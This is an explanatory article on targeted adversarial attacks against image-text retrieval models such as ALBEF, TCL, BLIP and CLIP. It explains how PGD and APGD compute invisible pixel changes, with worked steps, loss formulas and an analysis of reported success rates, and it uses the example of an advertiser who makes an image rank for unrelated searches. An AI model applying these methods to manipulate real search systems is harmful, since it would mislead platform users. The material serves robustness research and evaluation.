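# Targeted adversarial attacks on image-text retrieval models: how PGD, APGD and MAPGD differ

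## What does an attacker want from an image-text retrieval model?

An image-text retrieval model ranks images for a written query, and texts for an image. A photo platform can use one to search untagged pictures, because the model compares the words of the query with the content of the picture itself. Anyone who can upload a picture therefore controls part of the input to the ranking. In an adversarial attack, the attacker computes changes to the picture's pixels that are too small for people to notice but make the model's ranking wrong.

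*Most and Least Retrievable Images in Visual-Language Query Systems*, a 2022 conference paper by Zhu, Ning and colleagues, describes a dishonest advertiser who has a picture of dog treats and a list of 100 unrelated category names, such as "bald eagle" and "totem pole". He computes a faint pattern of pixel changes, adds it to the picture and uploads the result. To a person it still looks like an advert for dog treats, but users who search for "bald eagle" or "totem pole" find it among the top results.

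The attacker wants an image to rank high for an unrelated query. Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, compared three ways of computing the pixel changes for such an attack. PGD (projected gradient descent) changes the pixels in many small steps of fixed size. APGD (Auto-PGD) adds a momentum term and reduces the step size as it runs. MAPGD (masked APGD) is APGD with function words, such as "the" and "of", hidden from the model. They tested all three on the retrieval models ALBEF, TCL and BLIP. How these models compute their rankings determines what an attack has to achieve.

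### One query through ALBEF

A retrieval model turns each image and each text into an embedding, a list of usually a few hundred numbers. Training uses many captioned images and a contrastive loss, which moves an image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The trained model can then score any image against any text by comparing their embeddings. If both embeddings are vectors of length 1, their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. This score, called the contrastive similarity, is close to 1 for a good match and lower for a poor one. The model computes each embedding without the other input, so a platform can embed its whole collection once and store the results.

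ALBEF follows this with a slower, closer comparison. In *Align before Fuse*, Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) built the model from an image encoder, a text encoder, and a fusion encoder that combines their outputs. Suppose somebody searches 1,000 photographs for "a bald eagle on a branch".

The image encoder, a 12-layer vision transformer, has already processed the photographs. ALBEF resizes each photograph to 384 by 384 pixels and cuts it into 576 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which the encoder relates to one another. The encoder outputs one vector for each patch and one for the whole picture. The text encoder, a 6-layer transformer, outputs one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the query and one for the whole sentence.

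ALBEF then shrinks the two whole-input vectors to 256 numbers each, scales them to length 1 and takes their dot product, called the contrastive similarity. It does this for each of the 1,000 photographs and shortlists the *k* with the highest scores. Li and colleagues tried shortlists of 128 and 256, among other settings.

Only the shortlisted photographs reach the fusion encoder. It has six layers, and in each one the text tokens attend to the image patches through cross-attention. The vector for "eagle", for example, takes in information from the patches, weighted by how relevant each patch is to it. A small classifier at the end turns the result into a probability that the photograph and the query match. ALBEF orders the shortlist by this probability, called the matching score.

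A shortlist saves computation because the fusion encoder has to run afresh for every pair of image and text. A test set of 1,000 images with five captions each has 5 million pairs, but a shortlist of 128 images per caption reduces that to 640,000. This seems to sacrifice very little accuracy. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, average recall for text-to-image retrieval was 93.99% with a shortlist of 128 and 93.95% with one of 256, compared with 90.95% when ranking by contrastive similarity alone. For image-to-text retrieval, the second stage improved recall less, from 97.30% to 98.57%.

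The advertiser's image of dog treats must first have a high enough contrastive similarity to "bald eagle" to enter the shortlist, then beat real eagles on the matching score. Entering the shortlist is harder in a larger collection. A shortlist of 128 admits about one in eight images from a collection of 1,000, but only about one in 8,000 from a collection of a million. An attack that works mainly on the matching score can therefore look more dangerous on a small test set than it would be in a large collection.

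### TCL, BLIP and CLIP

TCL, which Yang, Duan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Vision-Language Pre-Training with Triple Contrastive Learning*, has the same three encoders as ALBEF, at the same sizes, but is trained differently. They objected that ALBEF's contrastive loss only aligns images with texts and does nothing to place similar images close together. They added a loss that pulls together two altered versions of the same image (cropped or recoloured differently, for instance), with a counterpart for texts. Another loss ties the whole-image vector to the individual patches, and the whole-sentence vector to the individual tokens, so that a few noisy patches cannot dominate the image vector. If an attack does much better on TCL than on ALBEF, the network's layout does not explain the difference.

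Tian and colleagues list 14 million pre-training images for both models, but they may have tested a version of TCL trained on only 4 million. The accuracy they report for undefended TCL on unaltered images (94.90% and 84.02%) agrees with what Yang and colleagues published for that smaller version.

*BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) departs further from ALBEF by replacing the separate fusion encoder with cross-attention layers inside the text encoder. The text encoder can encode text alone when these layers are switched off, or act as a fusion encoder and produce a matching score when they are on. BLIP also has a decoder, which Li, Li and colleagues used to write new captions for images from the web. They then used a filter to discard captions, old or new, that did not fit their image. They trained versions on 14 million and 129 million images.

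CLIP, probably the best known model of the family, has only an image encoder and a text encoder. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, call it an "aligned" model, in contrast to "fused" models like ALBEF and TCL. CLIP ranks by contrastive similarity only, so an attacker has to get past one ranking stage instead of two. Tian and colleagues left CLIP out because their proposed defence subtracts function words' attention to the image inside the fusion encoder, which CLIP lacks.

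Attack researchers still use ALBEF, a model from 2021, as a source model, meaning that they compute their adversarial images on it. It fills this role in three 2026 papers: *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, *HQA-VLAttack*, and *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*. *On Success and Simplicity* (July 2026) uses the usual set of ALBEF, TCL and two versions of CLIP, and adds BLIP. It also tries its attack on much newer chat models that accept images, including several of the GPT-5 family. Reusing the same models gives five years of papers a common reference point, but it also means that most of what is known in detail concerns networks of a few hundred million parameters.

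### The two test collections

Nearly all of these experiments use the same two sets of captioned photographs. Flickr30K has about 31,000 images with five captions each, and MSCOCO has about 123,000 with at least five each. Researchers train on most of the images and keep a fixed set for testing, with 1,000 in Flickr30K and 5,000 in MSCOCO. The usual measure is R@K, the share of queries whose correct item appears in the top K results.

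On unaltered Flickr30K images, ALBEF reaches an R@1 of 95.9% for image-to-text retrieval and 85.6% for text-to-image. Image-to-text retrieval is easier, partly because any of an image's five captions counts as correct. On MSCOCO, where the model has five times as many images to tell apart, the figures drop to 77.6% and 60.7%.

These numbers conflict with the main comparison. Tian and colleagues print the same two Flickr30K figures under the opposite headings, 95.90% for text-to-image and 85.60% for image-to-text, most likely because the labels were swapped. They also say the image encoder uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, while the ALBEF paper has 16 by 16.

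### Kinds of attack

The dog-treats advert is a targeted attack because it must produce a result that the attacker has chosen. An untargeted attack only has to stop the model from returning the correct result. It succeeds if searching with a photograph's caption no longer returns that photograph, whatever comes up instead.

The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks matters in a model with two stages. An untargeted attack can succeed at either stage, by keeping the image off the shortlist or by giving it a poor matching score once it is there. Zhang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on ALBEF, changing only the image. On Flickr30K, attacking the output of the image encoder made the top result wrong in 59.2% of image-to-text cases, and attacking the output of the fusion encoder did so in 60.0%. In a targeted attack, the image has to do well at both stages. Success rates from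 the two kinds of study are therefore not directly comparable, even where the papers use the same name for them.

Every attack of this sort has a budget, written epsilon (ε), which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. A colour image stores three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. Models rescale these values to lie between 0 and 1, so the budget is written as a fraction of 255. With a budget of 4/255, or about 0.016, the attacker can change a value of 120 to anything from 116 to 124.

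A change of four steps in 255 is hard to see. But an image of 384 by 384 pixels has 442,368 values, and the attacker can change each one separately so that a great many tiny shifts all push the score the same way. Tian and colleagues used budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Zhu and colleagues used 0.03, which is just under 8/255 and almost twice Tian and colleagues' larger budget.

The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its gradients, which show whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the score. Every attack in the main comparison is white-box, and the attacker can also see the defence. Without that access, the attacker can compute the image on their own source model and try it on the model they want to attack. If it works there too, the attack is said to transfer.

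### Two demonstrations from 2022

Besides placing a single advert, Zhu and colleagues used APGD on several versions of CLIP to make images that each match many texts. The attack raised the image's similarity to whichever keyword on a list currently matched it worst. For Flickr30K, the list held 2,000 words that are frequent in its captions. They then queried with whole captions, which the attack had not targeted. The altered image ranked first for 87.6% of these captions on a CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder (ResNet-50), and for 40.9% on one with a vision transformer.

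They also made the reverse, an image that ordinary queries cannot find. Here the targeted attack protects privacy. In their example, a user wants to share a photograph of a boy on a skateboard without letting strangers search for it. He alters the image to move it away from every word that describes it and towards a secret string, "aq1wert". In the Flickr30K tests, such images never appeared in the top 50 for any caption, and came first for the secret string at least 97% of the time.

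Hu, Chen and Li (2022), in *Towards Making a Trojan-Horse Attack on Text-to-Image Retrieval*, used a visible change instead of an invisible one. Because QR codes are common on adverts, they altered only a QR code in the top right corner of the picture. They set no limit on how much its pixels could change, but added a penalty to keep it scannable. An attacker cannot know in advance what people will type, so they targeted each code at a single word, such as "cow", averaging over up to 500 sentences that contain it. With these adverts in the collection, 97.2% of the Flickr30K queries they tested on CLIP had at least one in the top ten. The share of queries with a relevant image in the top ten fell from 94.9% to 52.1%.

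Those attacks were all white-box. Hu and colleagues also attacked a CLIP model that they had fine-tuned on Flickr30K. When they computed the codes on that model, adverts reached the top ten for 77.1% of queries. The rate fell to 18.5% when they computed the codes on the original CLIP and tested them on the fine-tuned one. On MSCOCO it fell from 44.9% to 7.8%. Fine-tuning was enough to remove most of the attack's effect, even though the two models in each pair had the same architecture and original training.

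## How is a targeted attack set up, and when does it count as a success?

The advertiser with the dog treats has an optimisation problem to solve. Among all the pictures that differ from his own by no more than the budget, he needs the one that the model scores highest for "bald eagle". Call his picture *x*, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the target text *t*, and the change to the pixels δ. If S(*x*, *t*) is the model's score for a picture and a text, he looks for the δ that

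maximises S(*x* + δ, *t*), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ *x*ᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value *i*.

The first condition is the budget. The second keeps the result a valid picture, so a pixel value of 254 on the 0 to 255 scale, for example, cannot rise by four. Training uses gradients to adjust a model's weights, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the picture.

The attacker wants a high rank, but S is only a score, and its effect on rank depends on the direction of retrieval. In text-to-image retrieval, the altered picture is ranked against other pictures for the query *t*. Their scores do not depend on δ, so the altered picture can move up only if its own score for *t* rises. In image-to-text retrieval, the altered picture is the query, and *t* is ranked against other texts, including the captions that really describe the picture. All these scores change with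 δ, so the attacker can also raise the rank of *t* by lowering the true captions' scores.

### Contrastive similarity or matching score

ALBEF has two scores that could serve as S, the contrastive similarity *s*(*x*, *t*) and the matching score *m*(*x*, *t*). To raise the contrastive similarity, the attacker computes the text's embedding once, since it stays fixed during the attack, and then needs gradients only through the image encoder. To raise the matching score, the attacker also needs gradients through the fusion encoder, which takes more computation at every step.

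Each score determines only part of the ranking. Suppose an attack raises the matching score between the picture of dog treats and "bald eagle" to 0.99, but the picture still ranks 400th out of 1,000 on contrastive similarity. With a shortlist of 128, the picture is not among the candidates, so ALBEF never computes its matching score. This can happen because the contrastive similarity depends only on the image encoder's vector for the whole picture, while the fusion encoder, which produces the matching score, also uses the vectors for individual patches. Pixel changes that alter the patch vectors enough to raise the matching score may leave the whole-picture vector nearly unchanged.

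The shortlist is harder to enter in image-to-text retrieval because Flickr30K has five captions for every image. A shortlist of 128 has room for only one in 39 test captions.

An attack on the contrastive similarity alone has the opposite problem. It can put the image on the shortlist but may then fail at the classifier, which was trained on mismatched pairs that look right. When Li and colleagues trained ALBEF, they drew one wrong text for each image in a batch, and one wrong image for each text, favouring those with a high contrastive similarity. These "hard negatives" were ordinary photographs and captions, however, so training on them may not help much against optimised pixels.

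The natural solution is to attack both scores at once, and ALBEF's own training provides a way to do it. To fine-tune the model for retrieval, Li and colleagues minimised the sum of a contrastive loss and a matching loss. An attacker can take the same sum, declare the target text to be the correct one, and apply the gradients to the pixels. For the contrastive part, this means maximising

log [ exp(*s*(*x* + δ, *t*)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*(*x* + δ, *t*ⱼ)/τ) ],

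where the sum runs over the target and a set of other texts, and τ is a constant that the model learned in training. The value rises when the picture moves towards the target text, and also when it moves away from the others. The push away is strongest for the texts that currently fit best, which at the start are captions about dog treats. That is useful in image-to-text retrieval, where those captions are the competition. In text-to-image retrieval it does nothing for the rank, since the competitors there are other pictures.

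### Pushing a picture away from its own caption

An untargeted attack needs no target text. Zhang and colleagues maximised the difference between the embeddings of the altered and original images, regardless of direction. They measured this difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions, and used ten steps of PGD with a budget of 2/255.

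Their results on ALBEF depended heavily on which output they attacked. Attacking all the vectors that each encoder produces gave image-to-text success rates of about 60% on Flickr30K for both the image encoder and the fusion encoder. When they used the same algorithm, budget and model but attacked only the one vector that summarises the whole input, the rate fell to 48.7% for the image encoder and 20.5% for the fusion encoder. The large drop for the fusion encoder is surprising, because ALBEF computes the matching score from that encoder's summary vector.

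*A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability Regarding Unimodal Models and Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses a picture's own captions to guide the attack. The attack minimises the contrastive expression above, with the picture's true captions in place of the target. The paper shows that the gradient of this loss has two parts. One pushes the picture's embedding away from each of its captions with equal force, and the other pulls it towards the remaining texts, more strongly the closer they already are. The embedding therefore moves towards whichever wrong text is nearby. In a small test on the CIFAR-10 image collection, with the average embedding of each class standing in for the texts, this worked better than only pushing the picture away from its original embedding.

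Zheng and colleagues describe a targeted attack as one in which the attacker steers the embedding towards a chosen wrong description. This is harder than an untargeted attack. An untargeted attack on the dog treats can succeed by moving the embedding to a nearby wrong description, such as "a bowl of biscuits", whereas the advertiser has to move it to "bald eagle", however far away that is.

They also ran their attack after the fusion encoder, pushing the model away from a classifier's correct label. On visual entailment, where ALBEF has to decide whether a picture supports a sentence, accuracy fell from 79.91% to 5.66%. The matching score also comes from a classifier, with the labels "match" and "no match", so a targeted attack on it pushes an unrelated pair towards "match". This attack may not work as well, since the entailment attack only had to make the answer wrong.

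### The missing loss

Tian and colleagues give the budgets for PGD, APGD and MAPGD but do not state which of these objectives they used as the loss. Their code would show which, but in April 2026 the GitHub repository *Function-word De-Attention*, owned by michaeltian108, contained only a short description and a promise to publish the code.

There is indirect evidence both for and against an attack on the matching score. Tian and colleagues give the attacker access to their defence inside the fusion encoder, which would help most in an attack on that score. But they took their attack settings from two earlier studies of CLIP, which has no matching score. The evidence would also fit an attack on the sum of both losses.

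This is a serious gap because the choice of output mattered so much to Zhang and colleagues. A low success rate for PGD could mean that PGD is a weak algorithm for this task, or that its loss produced pictures that passed only one of ALBEF's two stages. If the three attacks did not share a loss, some of the difference between their success rates comes from the loss rather than from momentum, step sizes or hidden words.

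### Choosing the targets

Tian and colleagues assigned the target texts using a circular shift. With a shift of one place, the first picture in the test set gets the second picture's text as its target, the second gets the third's, and so on, until the last picture gets the first's. Every picture therefore gets another picture's text, and no two pictures share a target.

For the undefended ALBEF on Flickr30K, the targeted success rates in the appendix are all multiples of 0.1%. This is consistent with one attack on each of the 1,000 test images, so a rate of 0.30% would mean the attack succeeded on three images.

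An attack succeeds in text-to-image retrieval if the altered picture appears in the top 1 or top 5 results for the target text, and in image-to-text retrieval if the target text appears in the top 1 or top 5 results for the altered picture. The targets are whole captions, so this goal is narrower than the advertiser's, which uses a list of 100 names.

Tian and colleagues do not explain whether each altered picture competed against the original collection or against 999 other altered pictures. The second set-up could inflate the text-to-image success rates, because the photograph that belongs to the target text would itself have been moved towards some other text and would no longer be the attack's strongest competitor. An advertiser who uploads one altered picture to a platform would still have to compete with all the unaltered photographs of eagles.

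### Working out a success rate

Tian and colleagues describe their overall attack success rate (ASR) as the average of the rates at top 1 and top 5, but the numbers in their main table do not quite match this description. The table gives 3.38% for PGD on ALBEF in text-to-image retrieval on Flickr30K with a budget of 2/255. The appendix gives the raw rates and their change from the rates for unattacked pictures, a few of which rank high for their target text by chance. The last two rows here are calculated from those numbers.

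| PGD on ALBEF, 2/255 | Top 1 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before the attack | 0.10% | 1.00% |
| Rate after the attack | 0.30% | 7.50% |
| Gain | 0.20 points | 6.50 points |
| Room left for a gain | 99.9 points | 99.0 points |
| Gain divided by room | 0.20% | 6.57% |

A plain average of the two rates after the attack is 3.90%, and a plain average of the two gains is 3.35%. Averaging the last row gives 3.38%, the published figure. In symbols, if *b* is the rate before the attack and *a* the rate after it, both in per cent, each cut-off contributes

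100 × (*a* − *b*) / (100 − *b*),

and the ASR is the mean of the two results. Tian and colleagues do not print this formula. It is an inference from their tables, but a fairly safe one, because it also reproduces the 14.68% for APGD and the 65.88% for MAPGD in the same row, and all three figures at 4/255.

The correction is small and sensible, since it does not credit the attack with pictures that already ranked high enough. However, it is misapplied to the undefended ALBEF in image-to-text retrieval. No target text ranked in the top five before the attack, so the possible gain is 100 points, but the reported figures can be reproduced only by dividing by 99.9 and 99.0, the values for text-to-image retrieval. For MAPGD at 2/255, this raises the result from 58.50% to 58.85%. The figures for Tian and colleagues' own defence do not have this error, so the defence looks better by about a third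 of a point, which is too little to matter.

Averaging the two cut-offs also hides how high the pictures ranked. A picture in places two to five adds half as much to the average as one in first place, because it counts at one cut-off instead of two. Three of the 1,000 pictures attacked with PGD came first for their target text, and another 72 came second to fifth. An ASR of 3.38% could also describe an attack that put about 34 pictures in first place and no others in the top five. The PGD attack would be more useful to an advertiser on a site that shows twenty results at a time.

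### Are the two directions swapped?

Tian and colleagues list ALBEF's accuracy on unaltered Flickr30K images under the opposite headings from those Li and colleagues use. The MSCOCO figures are swapped in the same way.

The decimals in Tian and colleagues' tables indicate that the headings for accuracy on unaltered images are swapped. The Flickr30K test has 1,000 image queries and 5,000 text queries. An R@1 from 1,000 queries must be a multiple of 0.1%, and every Flickr30K figure under the text-to-image heading is one. The image-to-text heading has values like 84.02% and 81.44%, which are impossible with 1,000 queries but match 4,201 and 4,072 correct answers out of 5,000. The figures under "image-to-text" must therefore come from text queries.

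The attack success rates probably have the correct headings despite this. Before any attack, ten of the 1,000 pictures in the text-to-image table were in the top five for their target text, while none of the target texts in the image-to-text table were in the top five. Correct headings would produce roughly this difference. A text query has one correct picture, which leaves four of the top five places for unrelated ones. A picture has five correct captions, which can fill all five places, and thousands of other texts could take any places left.

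### Why targeted and untargeted rates do not compare

Tian and colleagues ran targeted and untargeted attacks under nearly identical conditions. Against the undefended ALBEF on Flickr30K, with a budget of 2/255, PGD had an untargeted success rate of 72.67%, averaged over both retrieval directions. Its targeted success rate was 2.04%.

The same damage to a model can produce a high success rate for untargeted attacks and a low one for targeted attacks, so a gap between the two rates doesn't show that ALBEF is weak against one kind of attack and robust against the other. For example, if an attack destroyed all the information in the images, the model would rank them at random. For a text query with 1,000 images to choose from, the top result would be wrong 99.9% of the time, which is almost complete success for an untargeted attacker, but a targeted attacker's chosen image would come first only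 0.1% of the time.

The two rates also involve different queries. In text-to-image retrieval, an untargeted attack on the advert is aimed at searches for "dog treats" and a targeted one at searches for "bald eagle", and a picture could rank high in both searches. In image-to-text retrieval the goals are closer, because when the target text ranks first, the true captions can't.

The targeted and untargeted success rates also have different denominators. The targeted rate is measured against the pictures that were not already accidental hits, which is nearly all of them. Tian and colleagues describe the untargeted rate as the drop in recall, but each printed rate and the recall that remains add up to 100% (78.54% and 21.46%, for instance), even though recall was below 100% before the attack. The untargeted rate is therefore probably a share of the queries that the model answered correctly before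 the attack. A model that makes more mistakes on unaltered images would have fewer queries in that count.

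## How do PGD and APGD find the perturbation?

With a budget of 4/255, each of the picture's 442,368 pixel values can take up to nine whole-number levels, so the advertiser cannot try every combination. PGD and APGD both start from a picture within the budget and follow the gradient of the score uphill. They differ mainly in how far they move at each step.

### PGD, one step at a time

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described PGD as an attack on image classifiers, where it raises the model's error on the correct label. The same procedure can raise the score S between a picture and a target text:

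1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of S with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value up by a fixed step η if its gradient is positive, and down by η if it is negative.
4. Pull any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from 2 for a set number of steps.

In symbols, with *x*ₖ for the picture after *k* steps,

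*x*ₖ₊₁ = P[ *x*ₖ + η · sign(∇S(*x*ₖ, *t*)) ].

P is the projection in item 4. On the 0 to 1 scale, it limits a value that was originally *x*ᵢ to the range from max(*x*ᵢ − ε, 0) to min(*x*ᵢ + ε, 1).

Here are three steps on two pixel values, on the 0 to 255 scale, with a budget of 4 and a step size of 2. Pixel A was originally 120, so it can range from 116 to 124. Pixel B was originally 253, so it can range from 249 to 255, the maximum.

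| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 121 | 251 |
| Step 1 | gradient +0.003, moves to 123 | gradient −0.0004, moves to 249 |
| Step 2 | gradient positive, moves to 125, projection cuts it to 124 | gradient positive, moves to 251 |
| Step 3 | gradient negative, moves to 122 | gradient positive, moves to 253 |

In step 1, A's gradient is more than seven times as large as B's, but both values move by 2. Using only the sign ignores the gradient's size, but it suits a budget that limits each value separately. If *g*ᵢ is the gradient for value *i* and *d*ᵢ is a small change to it, the score rises by roughly Σ *g*ᵢ*d*ᵢ. When no change may exceed η, this sum is largest if every value moves by η in the direction of its gradient, and the rise is then η Σ |*g*ᵢ|. If the gradients average only 0.0001 in size, a single step of 2/255 over 442,368 values would raise the score by about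 0.35, which is large for a contrastive similarity because it cannot exceed 1. The estimate is reliable only close to the current picture, so PGD recomputes the gradient after every step.

### What goes wrong with a fixed step size

Suppose the score is highest when pixel A is at 122.6, and PGD has brought it to 121. The next step of 2 takes it past the peak to 123. The gradient is now negative, so the following step takes it back to 121, and the pixel alternates between these two values until the attack ends. If PGD used the gradient itself, its steps would get shorter near the peak as the gradient shrank. But PGD uses only the gradient's sign, which is +1 or −1 however small the gradient is. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that sign steps can fail to converge even on convex problems, which are easier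 because they have no false peaks.

A smaller step size gets closer to the peak but needs more steps. With a step size of 0.1, a value that starts at 117 can reach at most 119 in 20 steps. In a real attack the peak also moves, because the best value for one pixel depends on the other pixels, which are changing at the same time.

The attacker therefore has to tune the step size, and no setting works everywhere. Mądry and colleagues used steps of a quarter of the budget on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), but a thirtieth of the budget on MNIST (handwritten digits). In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD on 43 classifiers with steps of a tenth, a quarter or twice the budget. A quarter did best most often. Steps of twice the budget were much worse on most of the classifiers but the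 best on a few. Croce and Hein think the defences in those few made the gradients unhelpful, so very large steps worked as a kind of random search.

Running PGD for longer doesn't solve this. In another test, Croce and Hein ran it for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes. The loss it was maximising levelled off after a few steps, except at very small step sizes, where it still ended no higher. A large number of steps is therefore poor evidence that an attack was strong.

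Mądry and colleagues had seen the same levelling off and interpreted it more favourably. For each image they tested, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points and found that the runs ended at different perturbed images with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses. If so, a better step-size rule should raise the loss only slightly.

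### APGD's update

APGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same paper, takes a PGD step and then mixes in part of the previous move:

*z* = P[ *x*ₖ + ηₖ · sign(∇S(*x*ₖ, *t*)) ]

*x*ₖ₊₁ = P[ *x*ₖ + 0.75 (*z* − *x*ₖ) + 0.25 (*x*ₖ − *x*ₖ₋₁) ].

The last term is the momentum. The very first step has no previous move to draw on, so it is an ordinary PGD step.

The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. Wherever a pixel value is, a step of that size reaches the edge of the range or overshoots it, and the projection leaves it at the edge. Take pixel A again, starting from its original 120 with a step size of 8. If its gradient is positive, then negative, then positive, PGD moves it to 124, 116 and 124. APGD also begins with 124, but its second step gives

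124 + 0.75 (116 − 124) + 0.25 (124 − 120) = 119,

and its third gives

119 + 0.75 (124 − 119) + 0.25 (119 − 124) = 121.5.

The momentum has damped the swings. If a value stays away from the edges and its gradient keeps the same sign, it soon moves by the full η at each step, because a move of size *m* satisfies *m* = 0.75η + 0.25*m*. If the sign flips at every step instead, the previous move is always in the opposite direction, so *m* = 0.75η − 0.25*m*, and the moves settle at 0.6η.

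In APGD, the influence of earlier moves fades quickly, and a move from two steps back has a weight of only one sixteenth. Momentum methods designed for transfer instead accumulate the gradients themselves before taking the sign.

### When APGD halves its step

Croce and Hein wanted APGD to search widely at first and then refine the best picture it had found. They fixed a series of checkpoints at which the algorithm either keeps its step size or halves it. For a run of N steps, checkpoint *j* falls at step *p*ⱼN, rounded up, where *p*₀ = 0, *p*₁ = 0.22 and

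*p*ⱼ₊₁ = *p*ⱼ + max(*p*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06).

Each gap between checkpoints is shorter than the last by 3% of the run's total steps, with a minimum gap of 6%. A 100-step run has checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

APGD halves the step at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the score.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best score has not improved since then.

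The first condition detects overshooting. The second is needed because an attack can raise the score on 75% of its steps, which is enough to pass the first, without improving its best score. This happens when the score keeps repeating a cycle in which it rises for three steps and falls back to where it began on the fourth.

The next table shows the schedule for 100 steps. For a budget of 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, the last column gives the step size if it starts at 8 and APGD halves it every time.

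| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Rising steps needed to pass the first condition | Step size after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 4 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 2 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 1 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 0.125 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 0.0625 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | too late to use |

The later steps can be much smaller than the gap between adjacent pixel values in an ordinary image file. An advertiser who has to save the picture with whole-number pixel values would lose some of that precision to rounding.

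Whenever APGD halves its step, it goes back to the highest-scoring picture so far and continues from there. A smaller step makes the search more local, so it makes sense to start from the best picture found. At the end, APGD returns the highest-scoring picture of the whole run. PGD as described above returns the picture from its last step, even if an earlier one scored higher.

With APGD, the attacker no longer chooses a step size, only the number of steps, which determines when the step size can be halved. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, runs APGD for 10 steps by default. For 10 steps, Croce and Hein's formula puts the usable checkpoints at 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8. At each of these, APGD halves the step size if even one step since the last checkpoint failed to raise the score, so it does very little of the wide search it was designed to do.

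### How much the step-size rule adds

Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on the 43 classifiers, using 100 steps and five random starts for each attack. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. They tested six versions of PGD, using three step sizes, each with and without APGD's momentum term. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers when the attacks maximised cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and on 35 when they used Croce and Hein's new loss, DLR.

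With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the PGD version that was most often best and 54.00% under APGD. With DLR, it was 50.47% under PGD and 48.53% under APGD. Switching from PGD to APGD therefore lowered robust accuracy by only one or two points, while switching APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by more than five. On average, these results fit the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues fairly well.

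Momentum does not explain much of the gain either. The PGD version in those averages already had the same momentum term as APGD, so the gain came from the step-size rule and the returns to the best picture. In a separate test with 1,000 steps, removing momentum from PGD clearly hurt it on MNIST but otherwise changed little.

These models are classifiers, and most had some form of defence. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026), a paper on attacks that use gradient signs, has results for retrieval. It adds shrinking steps to an existing untargeted attack called DRA. On MSCOCO, with ALBEF as the source model, the success rate at top 1 rose from 99.92% to 100% on ALBEF itself, where there was almost no room to improve. When the same images were tried on TCL, it rose from 88.78% to 90.29%, again a gain of a point or two.

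### Which losses make sense for retrieval?

APGD can maximise any function of the pixels that has a usable gradient. Croce and Hein's two losses assume a classifier with a fixed list of classes, which gives each class *i* a score *z*ᵢ, called a logit. If *y* is the correct class, cross-entropy is

CE = −*z*ᵧ + log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

Cross-entropy loss has a weakness in untargeted attacks. When the model is almost certain of the correct class, the gradient is nearly zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the pixel doesn't change. A model with very large logits can produce this effect without being any harder to fool. Against a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, APGD left 79.67% of images correctly classified with cross-entropy and 41.16% with a targeted form of DLR.

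DLR, short for difference of logits ratio, avoids the problem by dividing one difference between logits by another:

DLR = −(*z*ᵧ − maxᵢ≠ᵧ *z*ᵢ) / (*z*₍₁₎ − *z*₍₃₎),

where *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third highest logits. Multiplying every logit by ten changes nothing, because the factor cancels. In the targeted version, the logit of the target class replaces the best wrong one, and the denominator becomes *z*₍₁₎ − (*z*₍₃₎ + *z*₍₄₎)/2.

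A retrieval model has no fixed classes, but the attacker can treat a set of candidates as classes. For image-to-text retrieval, the candidates are texts and the logits are contrastive similarities divided by τ. Cross-entropy then applies directly, because the contrastive expression given earlier is the negative of the cross-entropy with the target as the correct class. The vanishing gradient is much less of a problem here than in an untargeted attack, because it appears when the target's probability is close to 1, and by then the target already ranks first among the candidates.

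In text-to-image retrieval, it makes no difference whether the attacker uses cross-entropy or the plain similarity *s*. The other candidates are now pictures whose scores stay fixed. If C stands for their combined exponentials, the attacker maximises

log [ exp(*s*/τ) / (exp(*s*/τ) + C) ].

The gradient of this expression is (1 − *p*)/τ times the gradient of *s*, where *p* is the altered picture's current probability. That factor is positive and the same for every pixel, so the signs of the gradient don't change. The expression also rises exactly when *s* does, so APGD would halve its step at the same checkpoints. Apart from rounding errors, the two runs would produce the same picture.

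The same reasoning applies to the matching score, whose classifier has only two labels. Maximising the probability of a match, its logarithm or the difference between the two logits leads to the same steps. DLR can't be used for this score because it requires a third-highest logit. It could work for image-to-text retrieval, which has thousands of texts, but the attacker would have to decide which of a picture's five true captions counts as the correct class.

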